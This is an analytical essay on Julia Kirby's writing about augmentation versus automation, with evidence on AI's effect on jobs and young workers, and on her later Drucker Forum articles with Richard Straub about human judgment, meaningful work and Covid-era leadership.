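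The average covers different results, depending on whether people or the machine did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the machine 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the machine 73 percent and the combination only 69 percent. People who are better at the task than the machine can tell when to overrule it, while people who are worse will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

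So augmentation works in that most people do better with a machine than without one. But Davenport's chess example makes a stronger claim, that a person and a machine together beat the machine alone. This tends to fail once the machine is better than the person, and machines have become better at many more tasks since those experiments. Medical diagnosis was an early example. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, fifty doctors diagnosed difficult cases, and half of the doctors had help from the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

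According to Garfin's *Which Half is Horse?*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has called the present a "centaur phase", in which people and machines do best together, and expects it to be short. Davenport and Steven Miller allowed for a similar end to this partnership in *Working with AI* (2022). One of the book's last headings is "If the Singularity Comes, All Bets Are Off". The singularity is the point at which machines do everything better than people.

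### Tasks, jobs and young workers

Davenport and Kirby also claimed that, for "the foreseeable future", almost every job would have major parts that machines couldn't do. Several of those parts have shrunk since. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016) draws four human strengths from the book: expert thinking, creativity, complex communication and physical dexterity. By 2023 Davenport thought that AI could already write, converse and create images better than many people.

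OpenAI measured the change in 2025 with a test called GDPval. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing plan, and others in the same field compared human and AI results without knowing which was which. In September the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. By December a newer one did so on about 71 percent. But the tasks came with full instructions. In many jobs the hard part is finding out what the client needs or persuading colleagues to agree, so the claim holds better for whole jobs than for the desk work within them.

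Even where the argument for augmentation holds, the number of jobs can still fall, as Davenport's example of the eight lawyers shows. *Working with AI*, his later book with Miller, describes 29 cases of people working with smart machines, and MIT Sloan quotes him as concluding that augmentation "doesn't appear to result in job loss". These cases can't settle the question, because he and Miller looked for people who were working with AI and so were unlikely to meet those who had lost their jobs to it.

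Payroll records avoid that problem. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, which cover millions of workers each month. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they compared the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with those least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed since late 2022, after they allowed for company-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such fall.

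They also used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly use it to learn or improve their own work. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. This is the closest to a direct test of Davenport and Kirby's distinction, and the result supports their argument, though some work may be easier to hand over whatever the employer intends.

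Other studies have had mixed results. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard (2025) followed about 285,000 American companies and found that those adopting generative AI cut back on junior workers, mainly by hiring fewer. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no effect on pay or hours and ruled out an average change of more than 2 percent. Their data end in 2024, and an average over people who already have jobs can miss a fall in hiring. In the United States, interest rates also began to rise and technology hiring began to slump in 2022. The Stanford researchers still found the decline when they left out technology companies, so AI is probably part of the cause, though its share is uncertain.

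Davenport has described the Stanford result as reduced hiring "in a couple of jobs", which understates the scope of a study that covered the whole range of occupations. Still, he has become less optimistic. In *AI, Jobs, and Uncertainty*, a 2026 interview with Babson Thought & Action, he said that the case for augmentation "was right for about a decade" and that some job loss is now likely. But he doubted that AI was the real cause of many layoffs that companies blame on it, because his research found that only 2 percent of the companies announcing them had the technology to replace the workers.

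His main concern is still the one he and Harris raised in 2005. In 2025 a technology executive at a large financial company told him that the company was hiring fewer beginners, and that its managers were discussing changing the staff structure from a pyramid to a diamond, with few people at the bottom and many experts in the middle. Davenport asked her where the experts would come from if the company no longer trained beginners, and she didn't know.

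## Later writing on human judgment and meaningful work

Since *Only Humans Need Apply*, Kirby has written mainly with Richard Straub about the work and decisions that should stay with people. Straub spent 32 years at IBM before founding the Peter Drucker Society Europe, the nonprofit that runs the Global Peter Drucker Forum. Kirby and Davenport took part in the Forum in fall 2015, when its theme was "Claiming our Humanity", and Kirby later became one of its organizers.

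Kirby's undated CV at European Forum Alpbach lists membership of the Peter Drucker Society and of the Forum's steering committee, without start dates. A June 2021 program from the Drucker Forum calls Kirby an ambassador for the event, and the Drucker Forum's invitation *The Care and Feeding of Innovation* (2026) calls Kirby its program curator. A curator presumably helps choose topics and speakers. Consistent with that, *AI Will Expose Leaders Who Think Like Machines* (Solis, 2025) credits Straub and Kirby with bringing Solis to the 2024 conference.

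Much of the later writing therefore also serves as conference material. It is short, invites debate, and contains much less evidence than the books.

### Solving problems as part of prosperity

"Meaningful Work Should Not Be a Privilege of the Elite" appeared on Harvard Business Review's website on April 3, 2017, and opened the Forum's series on that year's theme, growth and inclusive prosperity. Kirby and Straub begin with what different people mean by inclusive prosperity. Followers of the economist Thomas Piketty want to reduce income and wealth inequality. The Legatum Institute, a London think tank, is concerned with well-being more broadly. Eric Beinhocker and Nick Hanauer define a society's prosperity as "the accumulation of solutions to human problems", which makes innovation the main social duty of a business.

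Kirby and Straub accept that definition and add to it. They argue that people benefit from working on solutions as well as from using them, because solving a hard problem brings purpose, dignity and the pleasure of making progress. Two countries with exactly the same goods could therefore differ in prosperity if a small elite designs everything in one and most workers help with the design in the other.

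Managers should therefore redesign work as well as products. Online platforms let large numbers of people pool their observations of something like water quality, and machine learning can extend what each person can work out. But the same technology could automate mental work and leave many people with nothing to contribute. This is again the choice between augmentation and automation. Kirby and Davenport had told employers that augmentation would give them an advantage over rivals, but here the benefit to workers is reason enough to choose it.

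The psychological claim has decent support. Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer collected nearly 12,000 diary entries from 238 people at seven companies and found that people's best days were most often the days they made progress on work that mattered to them. However, the participants worked on creative projects, so the diaries are weak evidence about work in warehouses or call centers.

NUMMI, a California car plant that Toyota and General Motors ran together from 1984, is a better test for ordinary jobs. Assembly workers there timed their own movements and wrote their own procedures, tasks that General Motors had left to engineers. Paul Adler reported in Harvard Business Review in 1993 that absenteeism fell from at least 20 percent under General Motors to 3 or 4 percent, although most of the workers were the same people. But NUMMI had also promised to avoid layoffs, so participation can't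 explain the whole drop.

Kirby and Straub set income inequality aside early in the article, but it matters to that promise because who gets the money affects who will want to take part. Workers who help redesign a process may be helping to eliminate their own jobs, and they have little reason to offer ideas if the savings all go to shareholders.

### Aristotle and the pandemic

Kirby and Straub wrote the next article with Roger Martin, a strategy adviser and former dean of the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. Farnam Street's *Roger Martin*, a podcast page, calls him the world's number one management thinker of 2017. The Forum posted the article in November 2020, but Harvard Business Review had published it by October 2, when ArtsJournal's *Why We Need To Understand Aristotle’s Three Kinds Of Knowledge* (2020) quoted it.

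In *Leaders Need to Harness Aristotle’s 3 Types of Knowledge*, Martin, Straub and Kirby argue that working out what kind of thinking a problem needs is one of a leader's most important skills. They take their categories of thinking from Aristotle.

| Kind of knowledge | What it is for | Example | In a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techne (craft knowledge) | Making something with tools and methods | A farmer designs an irrigation system | Adopting better methods in operations |
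| Episteme (scientific knowledge) | Finding facts that "cannot be other than they are" | An astronomer asks why galaxies rotate as they do | Scheduling a factory |
| Phronesis (practical judgment) | Choosing when values compete and several answers are possible | A policymaker divides limited funds | Deciding on a merger |

One problem can call for more than one kind. A company running out of cash needs financial experts to find the best way through its loan terms and someone to judge which cuts will do the least damage in the long run.

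The article simplifies Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he lists five intellectual virtues, these three plus wisdom and intuitive understanding. He also reserved episteme for things that are necessarily so. A factory schedule doesn't qualify, because the best schedule changes whenever an order or a delivery changes. The simplification matters in the article's discussion of Covid-19, because the spread of a virus also depends on what people decide to do.

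Martin and colleagues write that in early 2020 the pandemic raised questions that had right answers, such as what kind of virus it was, where it came from, how it spread between people, who became most ill and which treatments helped. Leaders sensibly turned to scientists. But the outbreak soon became a social crisis too, and leaders had to decide on mask mandates, large gatherings, business closures and nursing homes. Martin and colleagues think that leaders who had promised to "follow the science" kept treating these as scientific questions, and were paralyzed when test results were hard to collect and compare.

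A ban on visitors to nursing homes shows the difference. How many deaths it prevents is a question of fact. Better data would make the choice clearer, but someone would still have to decide whether having fewer residents catch the virus matters more than letting them spend what may be their last months with their families.

The authors' main example is Britain, where the government relied on a model from Imperial College London that, they say, predicted the spread "quite inaccurately". This criticism is a little unfair, because the model's best-known figure, about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, was for an epidemic that nobody tried to stop. But the Imperial researchers wrote that they had not considered the ethical or economic implications of the policies they compared, which supports the article's larger point.

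As an example of the mistake, the authors describe a government official who raised practical and political concerns at the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, where members reminded him that he was there only to observe. But keeping politics out of a scientific committee helps get honest answers to factual questions, provided that ministers then weigh those answers against everything else. The mistake was to talk as if the science had made the decision. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK's Covid inquiry in 2023 that "following the science" had become a millstone round the scientists' necks.

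The confusion also doesn't explain everything that went wrong. In 2025 the inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Ministers acted late partly because they and their advisers underestimated how far the virus had already spread, which more testing would have helped them see. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they paint "with a broad brush" and that some leaders did better than others. They don't name those leaders, so readers can't check whether the ones who did well were the ones who treated the pandemic as a matter of political and ethical judgment.

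### "The Human Imperative"

In February 2021 Kirby and Straub published an abstract for that November's Forum on the place of people in an age of AI. They described a growing tension between technocrats, who see a crisis as a good moment for a large-scale "reset" of a flawed system, and humanists, who reject sudden redesign because people need what Drucker called a balance between "change and continuity".

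Most of the abstract consists of questions for speakers to debate. These include whether organizations should rely more on data and analytics when conditions change quickly, and what remote work will do to people as social animals. Others are why organizations find it so hard to learn from their mistakes and how management education should change. The abstract contains no direct answer to a further question, which camp has the better way forward.

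The introduction is less neutral. Kirby and Straub write that "data-driven" decisions often fall short of sound judgment, which combines science with common sense "however tainted by cognitive biases". They also credit human creativity and judgment with the scientific breakthroughs of the pandemic, though the vaccine makers also used a great deal of computing. Even some of their questions are slanted. For example, they ask whether Drucker's balance is still a valid principle just after remarking that it "means nothing to a computer". In a shorter version, they omit both the claim about data-driven decisions and the admission about biases, and say only that "others insist" on the need for people with common sense.

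The two camps are also a poor guide to what people believe. A hospital can use software to detect infections early without wanting to redesign society. Wolfgang Lassl similarly suggested, in a reader's reply in the Drucker Forum's *Comments on* (2021), that the problem might be technocratic uses of technology rather than technology itself. Raymond Hofmann thought the contrast left out more basic questions, such as why management has never become a true profession with enforced standards, and what it means to be human.

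### Can data improve a choice between values?

The admission about biases leaves out the inconsistency of human judgment. Even when decisions don't lean in a particular direction, they can depend on who makes them. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases separately. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

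Unlike people, formulas produce the same result from the same facts every time. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a statistical rule. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a handful of studies.

Kirby and Straub could reply that these are predictions, which have right answers, and that they are defending judgment about values. But many decisions involve both. A judge setting bail, for example, weighs a defendant's freedom against the risk that the defendant will not return to court. Using New York City records, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated the effect of having an algorithm rank defendants by that risk. They found that missed court dates could fall by up to 25 percent with the same number of people in jail, or that the city could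 jail up to 42 percent fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

The algorithm can't determine which of these is better, because that depends on how much freedom is worth. Yet either would improve on the judges' record in one respect without making it worse in the other. So data can improve a choice between competing values even when nobody agrees on how to weigh them. The estimate assumes that the judges had no other good reasons for their decisions, such as a defendant's family duties, and an algorithm uses only what somebody has chosen to measure. That is a serious limit in the nursing-home case, because deaths are much easier to count than loneliness.

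In *Decision-Making in the Face of High Risk and Uncertainty*, Hixson (2022) describes a similar division among the speakers at the 2021 Forum. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer said that algorithms work well in stable, well-defined settings but poorly where human behavior affects the result. The economist John Kay argued that most important decisions are unique, and that many supposed errors are reasonable adaptations to a changing environment. Davenport agreed that machine learning is of little use where a decision needs intuition, but he was not comfortable with intuition alone. He preferred to combine AI with simple rules and have a person interpret the results.

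Gigerenzer's work gives Kirby and Straub less support than it seems to. With the Bank of England, he developed simple decision trees for predicting which banks would fail, as an alternative to the complicated risk models in banking regulation. A decision tree is itself an algorithm. Anyone who follows it reaches the same answer, so it removes the inconsistency of unaided judgment.

Kirby and Straub are right that a leader cannot learn from any amount of data how much one value should count against another. Their suggestion that judgment generally does better than data is less convincing, because once people have openly decided what matters and how much, they will often apply that decision more faithfully by following a rule than by judging each case.

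### Public work since 2022

Since then, Kirby's public work has mostly been at the Forum. John Kay (2022) announced an online discussion that June with Kirby and two others about managing performance beyond the single enterprise. Her most substantial signed piece from this period is *A Narrative for The Next Management*, published in March 2024. In it, Straub and Kirby (2024) argue that institutions from hospitals to schools are performing worse and losing public trust, partly because managers still use industrial-age methods. They want more trust, experimentation and decentralization, and hope the Forum will help combine these into a new discipline by its twentieth meeting in 2028.

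Straub and Kirby also warn of a "digital Taylorism". Frederick Taylor timed factory workers' movements in the late nineteenth century so managers could prescribe the quickest way to do each job. Straub and Kirby fear that AI could perfect this kind of control, and they say that public bodies in particular are using AI to reinforce old bureaucratic habits. They give no examples, so it is hard to judge how common this is.

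The warning is a change of emphasis from 2016, when Kirby and Davenport expected AI to free people from bureaucracy by taking over compliance work. Both can happen, since software that makes reports easier to produce also makes it easier to demand more of them. Straub and Kirby don't mention the earlier forecast or discuss whether language models have weakened the case for augmentation, a question Davenport has discussed.

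Johan Roos, a senior adviser to the Global Peter Drucker Forum, is more candid about a weakness in this line of argument in *Humanistic Management in the Age of AI*, a 2026 essay for the Forum. He considers a board that has ordered managers to replace staff with machines because it is cheaper in the short run. Roos concedes that humanistic management has not yet built the evidence a leader would need to argue for keeping the staff when that costs more. Kirby and Straub's 2017 article also lacks this evidence.

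Kirby's recent sessions have covered the same subjects. At the 2025 Global Peter Drucker Forum, Kirby chaired a panel on the wisdom and judgment that leaders need in the age of AI, and also chaired a lecture by Amabile on what happens to people when meaningful work ends at retirement. In June 2026, Kirby hosted an online conversation between Martin and Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School. In the abstract for that conversation, *The Care and Feeding of Innovation*, Kirby (2026) blames bureaucracy and "systems designed for yesterday's successes" for holding back people who would otherwise innovate. This is close to the 2017 argument that managers should redesign work so more people can solve problems.

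The Drucker Forum's November 2026 program lists Kirby as moderator of a talk on AI and accountability for young managers, and as chair of a panel with Gigerenzer and Martin on making high-stakes decisions with very little relevant data. Martin had already addressed the panel's question briefly in the Drucker Forum's *About the courage to move* (2026), where he advised managers to run experiments instead of insisting on proof that an idea will work. Because experiments produce new data, his advice is quite different from trusting judgment over data.
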